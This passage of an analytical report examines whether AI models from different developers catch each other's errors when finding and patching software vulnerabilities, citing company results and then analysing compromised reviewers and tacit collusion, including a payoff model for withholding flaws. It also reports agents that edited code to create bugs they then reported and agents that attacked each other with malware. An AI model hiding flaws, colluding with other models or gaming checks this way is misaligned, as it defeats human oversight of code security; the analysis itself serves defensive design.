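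Newer models also seem to overrate their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and models preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a good reason not to let a model approve its own patches. It is weaker evidence for having another developer's model approve them, because the comparison was with human work, and another developer's model might also have preferred the weaker output.

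### Different habits when unsure

Leading models differ much more in what they do when they don't know an answer. Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many subjects and measures how often they guess wrongly instead of admitting that they don't know. In November 2026, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. A few weeks earlier, the firm had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, in figures published around the time of *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

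These differences could help a defender even if the models have the same gaps in their knowledge. If whether one model guesses doesn't affect whether the other does, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 would both guess wrongly on about 30% of the questions that neither can answer. For Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, the figure would be only about 2%. In nearly all the other cases, at least one model would say that it didn't know, and a person could look into the question.

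But this works only if the review process lets a model report that it is unsure. Otherwise, an unsure model may simply report nothing when searching for flaws, which causes the same confusion as a refusal, and the cautious model might even miss more flaws than the one that guesses. A defender can avoid this by asking for a verdict of flawed, sound or unsure on each piece of code. The rates also don't show that the models have different knowledge, since a model that guesses and a model that declines may lack the same knowledge. The rates come from questions about facts, and models may behave differently when they read code.

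### From test questions to missed vulnerabilities

When models search for flaws, there is no exact equivalent of two models giving the same wrong answer. A model that misses a flaw reports nothing, so two models that both miss it always give the same result. Kim's 60% therefore can't be used to estimate how often two models miss the same flaw. A defender needs to know how often both models are wrong on the same problem, whether or not their answers match.

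*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five chatbots from different companies on 500 everyday calculations. The chatbots got between 45% and 63% right, and their failures had correlations of roughly 0.40 to 0.65. If two chatbots each fail on 45% of tasks and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both will fail on about 33% of tasks, compared with 20% if their failures were independent.

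But when the models got the same question wrong, their answers often differed. For example, Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave three different wrong answers when asked how much $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% interest, compounded weekly. The correct answer was $53,892.27. Comparing their answers would have revealed that something was wrong, but comparing two models' reviews of a program won't reveal a flaw that both overlooked.

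An experiment by Goel and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the coincident-failure ratio. They trained small models and somewhat larger ones on a range of language tasks. After training, the larger models got about 86% right and the smaller ones 79%, and at least one of the two was right about 89% of the time. Both were therefore wrong about 11% of the time, compared with about 3% if their errors were independent. The ratio is nearly 4, close to that of the coding agents described earlier, though the models in this experiment were far smaller than those a defender would use.

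Tests with real vulnerabilities also show that models' mistakes partly overlap. *QuiLL* (2025) required models to detect a flaw and explain it correctly. Nearly all the models did this for some vulnerabilities, and none did for several others. Some weaker models succeeded mainly on a subset of the vulnerabilities that stronger models explained correctly. Pairing one of these weaker models with a stronger one would add almost nothing, even if they came from different developers.

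*Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) is more encouraging. It compared five models on sets of functions with and without flaws, and each model caught some flaws that others missed. But the same was true of versions of one model saved at different stages of its training. Some of the variation between developers' models may therefore be random variation that a defender could get from a single model. A model that raises many false alarms will also by chance catch some flaws that others miss.

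Models' results seem to overlap more in repairing flaws than in finding them. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested 14 models on 56 vulnerabilities, and only two of the vulnerabilities were patched by exactly one model. The study concludes that combining the models would probably bring little benefit. However, this count can understate how much the models differ. It would exclude a vulnerability that only two models patched, even though replacing either of those two with another model would usually change the result.

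False alarms overlap less. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) had five models search records of computer activity for signs of an attack. Three or more models rarely raised the same false alarm, and 350 distinct false alarms came from only one or two. The study could not compare misses in the same way, because a model that labels everything harmless leaves no reasoning to examine. A second model may therefore be more useful for rejecting the first one's false alarms than for finding attacks the first one missed.

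The benefit of using different models also depends on how the defender combines their reports. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) combined several models and accepted a verdict only if it had 70% support. This rule reduced false alarms when the models checked patches. When they searched for vulnerabilities, it increased misses because it discarded correct reports that only a few models had made. Other vulnerabilities would have been missed under any voting rule, because finding them required knowledge of file systems that none of the models had.

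Most of these security tests used models that developers have since replaced, so a defender has to measure the pair it intends to use, which may take more than 100 known flaws. In the earlier example, two checkers each miss 10% of flaws. In a test with 100 flaws, both would miss about one of the same flaws if their misses were independent, and about seven if the same flaws were hard for both. The test could usually distinguish these two cases. But if half of the hard flaws were the same, both would miss three or four of the same flaws, which could also happen by chance in either of the other cases.

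## What cross-checking has achieved in security work

Models from different developers share many of their errors, but a second model may still be worth its cost if it catches enough of what the first one misses. Whether it does depends partly on how people combine the two models' work. By 2026 several security teams were using more than one model to check real code. They found many flaws, but few checked how many they would have found by running their best model twice.

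### Three ways to combine two models

An organisation can let either model raise an alarm, require both to approve an action before it goes ahead, or have them take turns within one investigation.

If either of two models can raise an alarm, a flaw escapes only when both overlook it, so fewer flaws are missed, but there are more false alarms. Suppose two reviewers each wrongly block 5% of clean code changes, or 50 out of 1,000. If they err independently, both will block the same change only 2.5 times on average, so together they block 50 + 50 − 2.5 = 97.5 clean changes, or 9.75%, and programmers have to deal with nearly twice as many wrong blocks as they would with one reviewer.

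The effect of requiring both models' approval depends on what they are approving. If both must approve a code change, either one can block it, so fewer harmful changes get through but more harmless ones are blocked, just as when either model can raise an alarm. If both must approve a bug report before a person sees it, either one can discard it, which removes most false alarms but also loses every real flaw that either model fails to recognise.

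The table compares these options for two models that each miss 10% of flaws and wrongly flag 5% of clean changes. Half of the flaws that are hard for one model are also hard for the other, as in one row of the earlier worked example. The models' false alarms are independent.

| Arrangement | Flaws missed | Clean changes wrongly flagged, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% | 50 |
| Either model can stop a change | 3.6% | 98 |
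| Both models must confirm a flaw | 16.4% | 2.5 |

Because most changes are clean, the extra false alarms can easily outnumber the extra flaws caught. If 10 of every 1,000 changes contain a flaw, the first model catches nine of them and raises about 50 false alarms. Letting the second model flag changes too catches 0.64 more flaws on average and adds 47 false alarms, which is 73 for each additional flaw. If someone needs half an hour to dismiss each false alarm, catching each additional flaw takes about a working week. A bank might accept that for a hole in its login system, but few organisations would for a minor bug.

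The arrangements also differ in how much work the models must do. If either model can raise an alarm, both have to read all the code. If the second model only confirms the first one's reports, it has much less to read. Models that take turns need no more steps than a single model would. However, each continues from where the other left off, so researchers can't use the models' separate miss rates to predict how well they will do together and have to test this by experiment.

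### XBOW's experiment with alternating models

XBOW sells an AI system that tests websites by trying to break into them. *Agents Built From Alloys* (Ziegler, 2025) describes the company's own test of this system, which used models that their developers have since replaced. In each task, XBOW gave an AI agent one part of a website to examine and a kind of flaw to look for. The agent had 80 steps to prove the flaw existed, and in each step it could run a command, write a short program or use one of XBOW's tools.

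Some agents used a single model throughout. The mixed agent picked randomly between Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro before each step. Both models worked in a single conversation with no sign that another model was involved, so each treated the other's steps as its own.

XBOW then calculated how often at least one of two separate attempts would solve a task.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Solved by at least one |
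|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% |
| Sonnet 4.0 | Sonnet 4.0 | 57.5% |
| Sonnet 4.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.2% |
| Mixed agent | Mixed agent | 68.8% |

For a defender who already uses Sonnet, the relevant comparison is between the second and third rows. Adding Gemini to one run of Sonnet helped no more than running Sonnet again. As the theory predicts, the mixed pair beat the 52% average of the two same-model pairs, but Sonnet was enough better than Gemini to cancel out that advantage. A second developer's model has to find more new flaws than a second run of the better model would, and comparisons with a single run don't test this.

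Sonnet and Gemini had quite different strengths. If a and b are their failure rates on a given task, the table gives the average of (a − b)² as 0.536 + 0.425 − 2 × 0.428 = 0.105. The square root is 0.32, so their chances of failing on a given task typically differed by about 32 percentage points. Even differences that large only made up for Gemini's lower overall success.

The mixed agent did much better, which Ziegler attributes to tasks often needing several good ideas. Breaking into a site might require guessing how its login works and then noticing that its image upload accepts programs. If only Sonnet tends to produce the first idea and only Gemini the second, an agent using either model alone will get stuck, but a mixed agent can use both ideas.

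The best evidence in XBOW's test that the choice of developer matters is that mixing models from different developers beat using either model alone, while mixing models from the same developer did not. When XBOW mixed Sonnet 4.0 with the older Sonnet 3.7, or Sonnet with Anthropic's smaller Haiku, the agent performed only as well as the average of its two models. The gain from mixing developers was largest for Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose success rates across tasks had the lowest correlation, at 0.46.

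The gain may not carry over to other kinds of security work. Ziegler expects little benefit when a task advances steadily rather than through occasional insights, and found that a much weaker model could worsen the mixed agent's performance. Reviewing a short patch may take a model only a few steps, giving two models little chance to contribute different ideas. XBOW's tasks also had a clear test of success, so an agent that followed a false lead wasted some steps, whereas a reviewer that follows one may approve a flawed patch.

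### What companies have reported

Okta, which makes login software for other companies, used both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber and Anthropic's Mythos Preview to search hundreds of code repositories for flaws, as Guillardoy and Nickels describe in *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models*. Okta also built four pipelines, which are fixed sequences of steps for the models to follow, and ran both models through them.

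Okta accepted that this would produce duplicates and possibly more false alarms, making the reports more work to sort. Its engineers spent many weeks checking, reproducing and reporting the flaws. They often had to lower the models' severity ratings, for example because a model had wrongly treated code as exposed to the internet.

Okta's experience shows that using two models is practical for a large company, but not what the second model added, because Guillardoy and Nickels don't report how many flaws each model found or how many both found. They do report that different sequences of steps tended to find different kinds of vulnerability, and that the best results came from pairing the models with people who knew the code. A company with access to only one developer's model could also vary the steps and pair the model with people who know the code.

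The same gap affects the results from Palo Alto Networks described earlier, because Axios gives no separate figures for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

In *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, describes using one model to search for flaws and a different one to judge the results, remove duplicates and prepare fixes. Cloudflare argues that the second model is an unbiased check because it has different weights and training data, but the company names neither model, so outsiders can't tell whether they come from different developers.

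A practical reason to split the work this way is that a model can be much better at one job than another. Axios reported that XBOW found Mythos extremely strong at auditing source code but weaker at confirming that an exploit worked.

Most of the heavy filtering in Cloudflare's figures can't be credited to the second model. The first model produced 20,799 candidate findings, of which about 12,057 survived checks within the discovery stage, which ran entirely on that model. Findings from another system brought the total to 13,841. The second model's stage then merged 5,442 duplicates and set aside 1,154 findings because they concerned the wrong repository or posed little risk. That left 7,245 for engineers to act on.

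The 1,154 findings are the closest measure of what the second model's judgement removed, and they make up 14% of the 8,399 left after deduplication. But a finding filed under the wrong repository may still be a real bug, and nobody had the first model judge the same findings for comparison.

The first stage of Cloudflare's process gives some reason to think that a separate role can help even without a separate model. One agent searches for flaws, and another agent running on the same model tries to disprove them. The second agent initially rejected 40% of findings, but this fell to 11% after Cloudflare gave the searching agents better information about the code. Cloudflare also requires a working test that runs on the original code for every confirmed finding, because agents sometimes edited the code to create the bug they then reported.

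Cloudflare says that different models each find a different share of the bugs in the same code, but it gives no overlap figures. It also reports that a single run finds only about half of what several runs find. Two runs of one model would therefore also produce different lists, so a defender can't tell how much of the difference between two models' lists comes from the models.

Changing how a group of agents works can have a similar effect. PentesterLab (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects, and compared agents that coordinated with agents that searched independently. The two approaches found surprisingly few of the same flaws. Anthropic ran both, so two searches can have little overlap without involving a second developer.

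### Microsoft's multi-model system

Microsoft has published more detailed results than Okta or Cloudflare. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes MDASH, a system that runs more than 100 specialised agents on several models. Some agents look for suspicious code, others argue for and against each finding, and others try to build an input that triggers the flaw. A leading model does the hardest reasoning, smaller models handle much of the debate, and a second leading model acts as an independent counterpoint. If one model reports a flaw and another fails to refute it, the system treats the finding as more credible.

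Cross-checking worked well on code with known flaws. MDASH found all 21 flaws that Microsoft had planted in a private device driver, with no false alarms. In older versions of two Windows components, it found 27 of 28 past vulnerabilities in one and all seven in the other.

Those scores measure the whole system, and Microsoft didn't test the same system with a single model. Microsoft argues that single-model systems would tend to miss two of the Windows flaws that MDASH found. In one, two parts of a program each tried to free the same block of memory, and the evidence was spread over six files. A strong clue was that another part of the code handled the same situation correctly. This explains why a system needs to compare distant pieces of code and work in stages, but one developer's model could also do that with the right software around it.

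Later results suggest that the software around the models matters a great deal. MDASH scored 88.45% on CyberGym, a benchmark in which systems try to reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) reports that the score rose to 96.5% after the company rebuilt parts of the system but kept the same models. The later score counts any crash the system caused, even through a flaw other than the intended one, so the two scores may not be fully comparable.

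Microsoft also examined the 52 tasks that the improved system failed. In eight it never found the right flaw, and in 34 it couldn't build an input that triggered the flaw. In the other ten, one stage found the flaw but the next rejected it as a false alarm. Requiring a second approval therefore made the system miss only 0.7% of the flaws that reached the approval stage, but the rate could well be higher in ordinary work, because CyberGym gives the system a description of each flaw.

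A second model can reject a correct finding because the first model explained it badly. In one case, the first stage correctly flagged that a program might use memory after releasing it, but described this only as a risk "if any destructor or cleanup code attempts to free" the memory. The second stage found no way for that to happen and rejected the report. When Microsoft tried newer models, GPT-5.5 identified the exact line that released the memory, which gave the second stage something to check.

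The newer models also allow a small comparison between mixing developers and using only one. OpenAI's models searched for flaws in the 52 failed tasks and checked the findings. Microsoft then tried three models on the last stage, where the system has to trigger the flaw.

| Model that tried to trigger the flaw | Tasks solved, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 19 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 21 |
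| OpenAI's GPT-5.5-cyber | 23 |

The all-OpenAI versions did slightly better than the mixed one. Microsoft warns that these tasks are too few to show which model is generally stronger. It also found that the three models used the same three strategies on different targets, and that GPT-5.5-cyber solved one task that the other two did not. The totals don't show how many tasks at least one of the three solved, which would indicate how far they complement each other.

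A system can also use several models and still depend mostly on one. According to Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash*, the new security model of that name handles up to 90% of MDASH's tasks, and the largest models handle the hardest ones. This costs half as much as using leading models. But if the same model finds most flaws and also judges most findings, the others offer little protection against its blind spots. A buyer who wants cross-checking should ask which model makes each decision, as well as how many models the product contains.

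### The AI Cyber Challenge

The 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge does not show whether models from several developers work better than models from one, because no team relied on a single developer. The seven teams' systems searched the same software under the same rules, but *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in every team's patching system, and Google's as well in five of them.

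The teams divided their model spending differently among developers. Team Atlanta, which won with 392.8 points, spent about $20,000 on Anthropic's models, $6,600 on OpenAI's and $2,800 on Google's. Trail of Bits came second with 219.4 points and spent $20,600 of its $21,100 on Anthropic's. Theori came third with 210.7 points and spent most of its model budget on OpenAI's.

These scores are weak evidence about the value of mixing developers' models. Zhang and colleagues, who include members of the winning team, attribute most of the gap to how reliably the systems ran over about 143 hours without human help. Trail of Bits and Theori both started well and then largely stopped scoring, probably because of the same problem. One version of the network tool Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space once the system had compiled it, enough to crash a system that managed its disk badly. The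 two teams favoured different developers' models but probably suffered a common-mode failure unrelated to the models.

Team Atlanta had planned for failures like this. It describes its design as "N-version programming with orthogonal approaches", and its three bug-finding systems differed more in their methods than in whose models they used. The system for C programs heavily modified the software it tested to track how it ran, and used language models sparingly. The multi-language system made few changes to the software and relied more on the models. The two shared as few parts as possible, so that one could fail without stopping the other.

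Hours before the deadline, Team Atlanta found an error that could have stopped its system from fixing any bugs. One line of code prevented the system from patching files with "fuzz" in their path, because those files normally contain only testing tools. In the last rehearsal, the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the name of every project. No project in the final had such a name, but if they had, using models from several developers would not have prevented the failure.

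### Patches from several agents

Team Atlanta's patching system allows a closer comparison. In *PatchIsland*, Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) gave five agents 92 flaws from the competition and ran each agent five times. The agents used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and also differed in how they worked. For example, one looked up more code whenever it needed to, while another first worked out what the program was supposed to do.

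The best two agents each patched 84 of the 92 flaws in at least one of their five runs, and all five agents together patched 87. Adding the other four agents to either of the best two therefore gained three more patched flaws, which is modest for five times as many runs. Running either of the best two more times instead would probably have added little, because most agents had stopped patching new flaws by their fifth run. The gain can't be credited to the choice of developer alone, because the agents also had different designs.

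These figures count patches that stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, but such patches can still be wrong. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports how often this happens with newer models. The team gave 63 crashes to ten set-ups, four using Anthropic's models, four OpenAI's and two Google's. Reviewers read all 630 patches. The best set-ups fixed about 45 of the flaws correctly, but about one in five of the patches that passed the automatic checks was wrong. Across all set-ups, 145 patches passed the checks without properly fixing the flaw.

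The 145 wrong patches were for only 34 of the 63 flaws. If they had been distributed at random, about 58 flaws would have had at least one. Even if the wrong patches were spread as evenly as possible over the 34 flaws, two set-ups would both get the same flaw wrong at least 1.6 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Some of this excess may come from the 13 of the 45 possible pairs that used the same developer's models.

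Many agents also made the same specific mistakes. When fixing a flaw based on Wireshark, they kept trusting the length given in a packet, which an attacker can set to anything. When fixing another, based on the logging tool Log4j, they limited a dangerous feature to a few approved protocols, but the correct fix was to switch it off.

Comparing the agents' patches helped when they differed. Team Atlanta tested this on flaws for which at least one set-up had produced a wrong patch. GPT-5.3 Codex chose among three to ten patches at a time, all of which had passed the automatic checks. For almost every group size, its choices were correct more often than the patches from any single set-up, and for the rest they tied with the best set-up. Three candidates were usually enough. The team suggests that a patch that only hides a crash is easier to spot beside a sound one.

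Having one model choose among patches proposed by several developers' models can reduce wrong patches without giving people more alarms to check. But the final decision still depends on one model. If that model shares a mistake with one of the candidates, it may choose the wrong patch, since reviewers tend to favour answers like their own.

### Older arguments for diversity in security

Security specialists argued for diversity long before they had language models. Ghanem cites Geer and colleagues, who in 2003 argued against relying on one operating system. If nearly every computer runs the same system, an attacker who finds one flaw can reach nearly all of them.

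A mixture of operating systems would limit the damage from a flaw, as the CrowdStrike outage suggested, but it doesn't make flaws rarer. Suppose an operating system has a 10% chance each year of a flaw that lets attackers take over every computer running it. A company with only that system has a 10% chance of losing everything. If it moves half its computers to another system with the same risk, and the two systems' flaws are independent, the chance of losing everything falls to 1%, but the chance of losing at least half rises to 19%. On average it loses as many computers as before. Because a break-in is now more likely, the company is worse off if an intruder needs only one computer to steal the customer database.

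Two antivirus programs that scan the same email work like a cross-check. A malicious attachment gets through only if both miss it, so the second program can reduce infections.

### If one of the models is compromised

The results from XBOW, Okta, Cloudflare, Microsoft and the AI Cyber Challenge all concern finding or fixing more flaws. None of these organisations reports testing whether one model would protect it if another had a backdoor or was deliberately hiding flaws. Their arrangements would give very different amounts of protection in those cases, and the one that finds the most flaws isn't necessarily the safest.

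Okta's approach is the most promising, because both models search the code for themselves. If one deliberately ignores a flaw, the other can still report it. The compromised model could try to hide that report among hundreds of false ones, but this would at least give the engineers a reason to investigate it.

XBOW's results suggest that defenders can gain this protection with little loss in performance. Replacing a second run of Sonnet with a run of Gemini lowered the share of tasks solved only from 57.5% to 57.2%. If Sonnet had been hiding flaws, a defender with two runs of Sonnet might have found none of them, while a single run of Gemini would still have solved between 23% and 46% of the tasks, given that two runs of Gemini together solved 46.4%. A defender could therefore have good reason to use the second developer's model even though it doesn't find more flaws in normal use.

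Having one model find flaws and another confirm them gives much weaker protection. If the first model is compromised, it can leave a flaw out of its report, and the second may never look at that code. If the second is compromised, it can dismiss a real finding as a false alarm. An attacker can therefore hide a flaw by compromising either model. The arrangement does help if a compromised first model invents flaws or proposes a malicious patch, provided the second examines the patch properly. Cloudflare also requires a person to review each fix before it goes into use.

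A defender can reduce this weakness without having both models read everything. The second model could search a random sample of the code that the first passed as clean, and a person or a third model could recheck a sample of the findings that the second rejected. If the second model searched 10% of the code passed as clean, the sample would usually miss a single flaw hidden by a compromised first model. If the first model hid 20 flaws in different places, the chance that the sample included at least one would be about 88%, although the second model would still have to recognise it.

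The mixed agent that did best in XBOW's test would probably protect a defender least, because each model accepts the other's earlier steps as its own work. A compromised model could record that it had tested a login page and found nothing, and the other would have little reason to test the page again. The compromised model would also take about half of the 80 steps, which gives it many chances to lead the investigation away from a flaw. A defender could keep most of the benefit and some of the protection by running a mixed agent first and then having each model search separately, without seeing the mixed agent's notes.

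## Could defending models coordinate without communicating?

A cross-check can fail because the models miss a flaw or because an outsider sabotages the check. It can also fail if models from rival developers each recognise a serious flaw but leave it out of the report, which they might do without ever having exchanged a message. Premise 4 rules out this last possibility.

Suppose two models review a change to a company's login system, and neither reports that the change lets an intruder skip the password check. Both may have overlooked the flaw. This would be a shared error and would involve no aim, meaning a result that a model reliably acts to bring about. Or each may have noticed the flaw and kept quiet because it expected the other to do the same. This would be tacit coordination, in which agents act on a joint plan without exchanging messages. The models may also have agreed to stay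 silent by communicating openly, for example by leaving notes in a folder that both can read.

The company receives the same clean report in all three cases. Using more varied models reduces shared errors, and separating the models prevents open communication, but neither measure reliably stops tacit coordination. Ordinary testing may miss it too, as it may miss a backdoor. A low coincident-failure ratio is therefore good evidence that the models rarely make the same honest mistakes, but it is almost no evidence about whether they would deliberately stay silent.

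### How agents can act together without messages

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate when they cannot talk. In one of his puzzles, two friends have lost each other in New York, and each has to guess where the other will wait. Any place will do if they both choose it. Many people choose Grand Central Station, which is a focal point, an option that stands out and that each person expects to stand out to the other.

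*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example. Two players each name a whole number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Players who chose at random would win 1% of the time, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100.

Focal points depend on what the players have in common. Hu, Lerer and colleagues point out in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) that the New York puzzle has an answer only because both friends know the city's landmarks. Aharon and colleagues show that players who find different things striking may have no focal point. If one friend thinks first of the station and the other of the Empire State Building, each can follow a sensible rule and they will still fail to meet.

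Agents can use a focal point to identify what they could do together, but each still needs a reason to trust the others to do it. In conditional cooperation, that reason is the agent's prediction that others who reason as it does will cooperate too.

The clearest case involves two copies of one program in separate rooms. Each can report the other's misconduct or keep quiet. Each does better by reporting, whatever the other does, so ordinary self-interest favours reporting. But the copies run the same reasoning on the same facts, so either both will report or both will keep quiet. If both do better when both keep quiet, a program that reasons this way will keep quiet. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational, since neither copy's choice causes the other's. The more practical question for a defender is whether models will in fact reason like this.

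Models from different developers are not copies, so they would have to estimate how likely the others are to reason in the same way.

### Yudkowsky's case against relying on diversity

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, argues that setting different AIs against each other stops working once they can reason well enough about each other's code. He gives the example of two AIs that hide their real goals. One wants to make as many staples as possible and designs microscopic machines. The other wants to make paperclips, and people use it to check the designs.

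The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets a dangerous design through, even without knowing that the checker wants paperclips. But the checker would have to verify the commitment by working out, from the designer's code or a range of codes the designer might plausibly have, that the designer will keep its word. Yudkowsky says that human-level intelligences could not do this.

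A second version of the example does not depend on an unusual theory of rational choice. The designer hides code in its design that the checker can see but people cannot. The code is for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two AIs. The design then works as a kind of message, although nobody watching for messages would find one. A patch could work the same way if it contained a weakness that both the AI that wrote it and the AI that reviewed it could use later.

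Yudkowsky takes the same position in a reply to K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who proposes using many AI systems to check one another. Yudkowsky thinks it is hubris to expect people to stop twenty far more intelligent systems from cooperating when all twenty would do better by it. He argues that the systems would not need similar goals, because unless their goals were exactly opposed, each would rather remove a shared obstacle and divide the gains than expose the others and lose everything. In his view, people could not join the arrangement because they cannot predict the systems' reasoning well enough to be trusted partners.

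For defending models, the argument comes down to four claims:

- Each model gains if a certain flaw stays hidden.
- Each model expects the others to see the situation in the same way.
- Each model can work out which flaws they should all hide.
- The gain is worth the risk that another model will report the flaw.

Models with different goals could still gain from the same weakness, because many goals call for the same resources. Computing power and freedom from restrictions are useful for almost any goal, so a hole in the software that restricts AI agents could benefit them all. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects that this applies only to systems with broad, long-term goals. A model that reviews one patch and then stops gains nothing from a weakness that might be useful next year, and developers who train for efficiency will tend to remove any planning that doesn't help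 with the task. The objection is less reassuring for agents that work for weeks, or for a model that acts to benefit its later copies. Still, nobody has shown that current models have broad, long-term goals. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 seems to have been trying to finish its exercise.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that very capable models should find each other predictable, because poor reasoners each go wrong in their own way while good reasoners increasingly resemble one another. The essay's case doesn't depend on this argument, since it holds that AIs with different goals would ally for ordinary reasons. A reader of the essay objects that some AIs will probably share some human goals and could form a coalition closer to people than to the other AIs. The argument from good reasoning also has a gap, because predicting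 a model requires knowing its goals as well as how well it reasons. Two excellent chess players can predict each other's moves because both want to win. A model trying to predict a reviewer from another company still has to know whether that company succeeded in training the reviewer to report what it finds.

Defending models that can't communicate would have trouble hiding the same flaws. They couldn't hide every flaw, because a company would soon drop a reviewer that never found anything, so they would have to report most flaws and hide the same few. If two models found the same flaws and each hid a random tenth, each would report about nine in ten of the flaws the other hid. The models would need a rule that stood out to all of them, such as hiding only flaws that weaken controls on AI agents. Very capable models might all arrive at that rule, but they would also have to apply it the same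 way in doubtful cases, such as a flaw in a general-purpose library that those controls use.

### Drexler's answer

Drexler thinks AI systems can be arranged so that collusion fails, even if all of them are inclined to collude. Collusion becomes harder as the number of systems grows and as their knowledge, abilities and roles differ more. He proposes having several systems suggest answers and several others criticise them, so that any one critic can expose a deception. Each system would be a fixed copy with no memory of earlier tasks, and would receive only the information its task requires.

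Yudkowsky's supporters can reply that superintelligent systems would infer from very little evidence that others like themselves exist. Drexler responds that systems this capable would also infer that there are systems unlike themselves, including specialists whose job is to catch them, and would correctly conclude that colluding was too risky. He also quotes Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who observed that the argument for robust collusion rested on unstated assumptions.

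Drexler claims that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one that fails does not refute the claim. But defenders need their own arrangement to prevent collusion, and a typical cross-check between two models falls well short of what Drexler describes. The table uses the conditions from Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which adds limits on communication to the earlier list.

| What makes collusion harder | Does a review by two developers' models have it? |
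|---|---|
| Many systems | No. Only one other model has to keep quiet |
| One report defeats the plan | Yes if either model can raise an alarm, no if both must confirm a flaw |
| Different histories and opposed goals | Partly. The developers differ, but both models have the same task and much the same training data |
| Little communication | Yes if the models work separately, although both read the same code |
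| One-off decisions that others cannot observe | Yes if neither model sees the other's reports or remembers earlier reviews |
| Little shared knowledge of the situation | Partly. The company need not mention a second reviewer, but a model may guess that there is one |

A company can make such coordination harder at little cost by starting each review afresh and keeping each model from seeing the other's reports. The rule for combining reports is the most important. If the company acts on a flaw only when both models confirm it, one hostile model can suppress the flaw on its own by not reporting it.

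Opposed roles are more difficult, since a model given the job of critic may not want to criticise. Current models do seem to take assigned goals seriously. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic put several Claude agents to work on the same code with slightly different goals, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents tried to stop each other and shut each other down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware. This is evidence against the idea that AIs will side with each other by default, even when they come from one developer. However, the experiment did not test the situation Yudkowsky has in mind, in which the agents have a common reason to deceive people.

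The two sides disagree less about present-day models than their argument suggests. Yudkowsky told Drexler that relatively weak AI systems might well fail to cooperate, but doubted that they could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones. Drexler thinks they could do a great deal, for instance by helping to build defences before stronger systems arrive. A company that wants its code reviewed this year doesn't have to settle that dispute, but it has to allow for the possibility that a later version of either model will reason much better about the other. No one knows how capable that version would have to be to do so.

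### When silence pays

A small example shows how the number of reviewers affects a model's risk of being caught withholding a flaw. Suppose several models find the same flaw, and each decides separately whether to report it. Reporting is worth 0 to a model. Silence is worth 1 if every model stays silent, but −3 if any of them reports, because people then learn that the silent models withheld the flaw.

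Let p be the chance that all the other models stay silent. The expected value of silence is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

which is above 0 only if p is above 75%. Even a model that would like the flaw to stay hidden should therefore report it unless it is fairly confident in all the others.

If a defending model thinks each of the others has a 90% chance of staying silent, the chance that they all stay silent depends on how many there are and whether they decide independently.

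| Other reviewers | Chance that all stay silent if they decide independently | Value of silence | Chance if one shared disposition decides for all | Value of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.60 | 90% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 81% | 0.24 | 90% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 73% | −0.08 | 90% | 0.60 |
| 9 | 39% | −1.45 | 90% | 0.60 |

If reviewers decide independently, a model does worse by staying silent than by speaking up when there are just three other reviewers. With nine others, it would need to be about 97% sure that each of them would stay silent too before silence made sense. This is the strongest form of Drexler's point about the number of models.

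The last two columns show Yudkowsky's side. If all the reviewers have the same disposition, they will all stay silent or all report, and the chance of silence stays at 90% however many there are. Ten copies of one model probably come close to this. Ten models from ten developers should be further from it, but nobody has measured how far. In a mixed case, a shared disposition might determine every reviewer's choice some of the time, while the nine others choose independently the rest of the time. Silence would then be the better choice only if the shared disposition determined the outcome in more than 71% of cases. Similarly, with honest mistakes, extra checkers help less when all of them find the same flaws hard to detect.

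The payoffs are invented, and other values move the threshold. If the penalty for exposure were 1 instead of 3, the required chance of silence would fall from 75% to 50%. If it were 9, the required chance would rise to 90%. Adding a reward of 0.5 for reporting raises the original threshold from 75% to 87.5%, and with a reward of 1, silence can never do better than reporting. However, these values describe what the model is trying to achieve. A developer can try to train a model to value reporting, but can't assume that the model will value a reward just because it is offered one.

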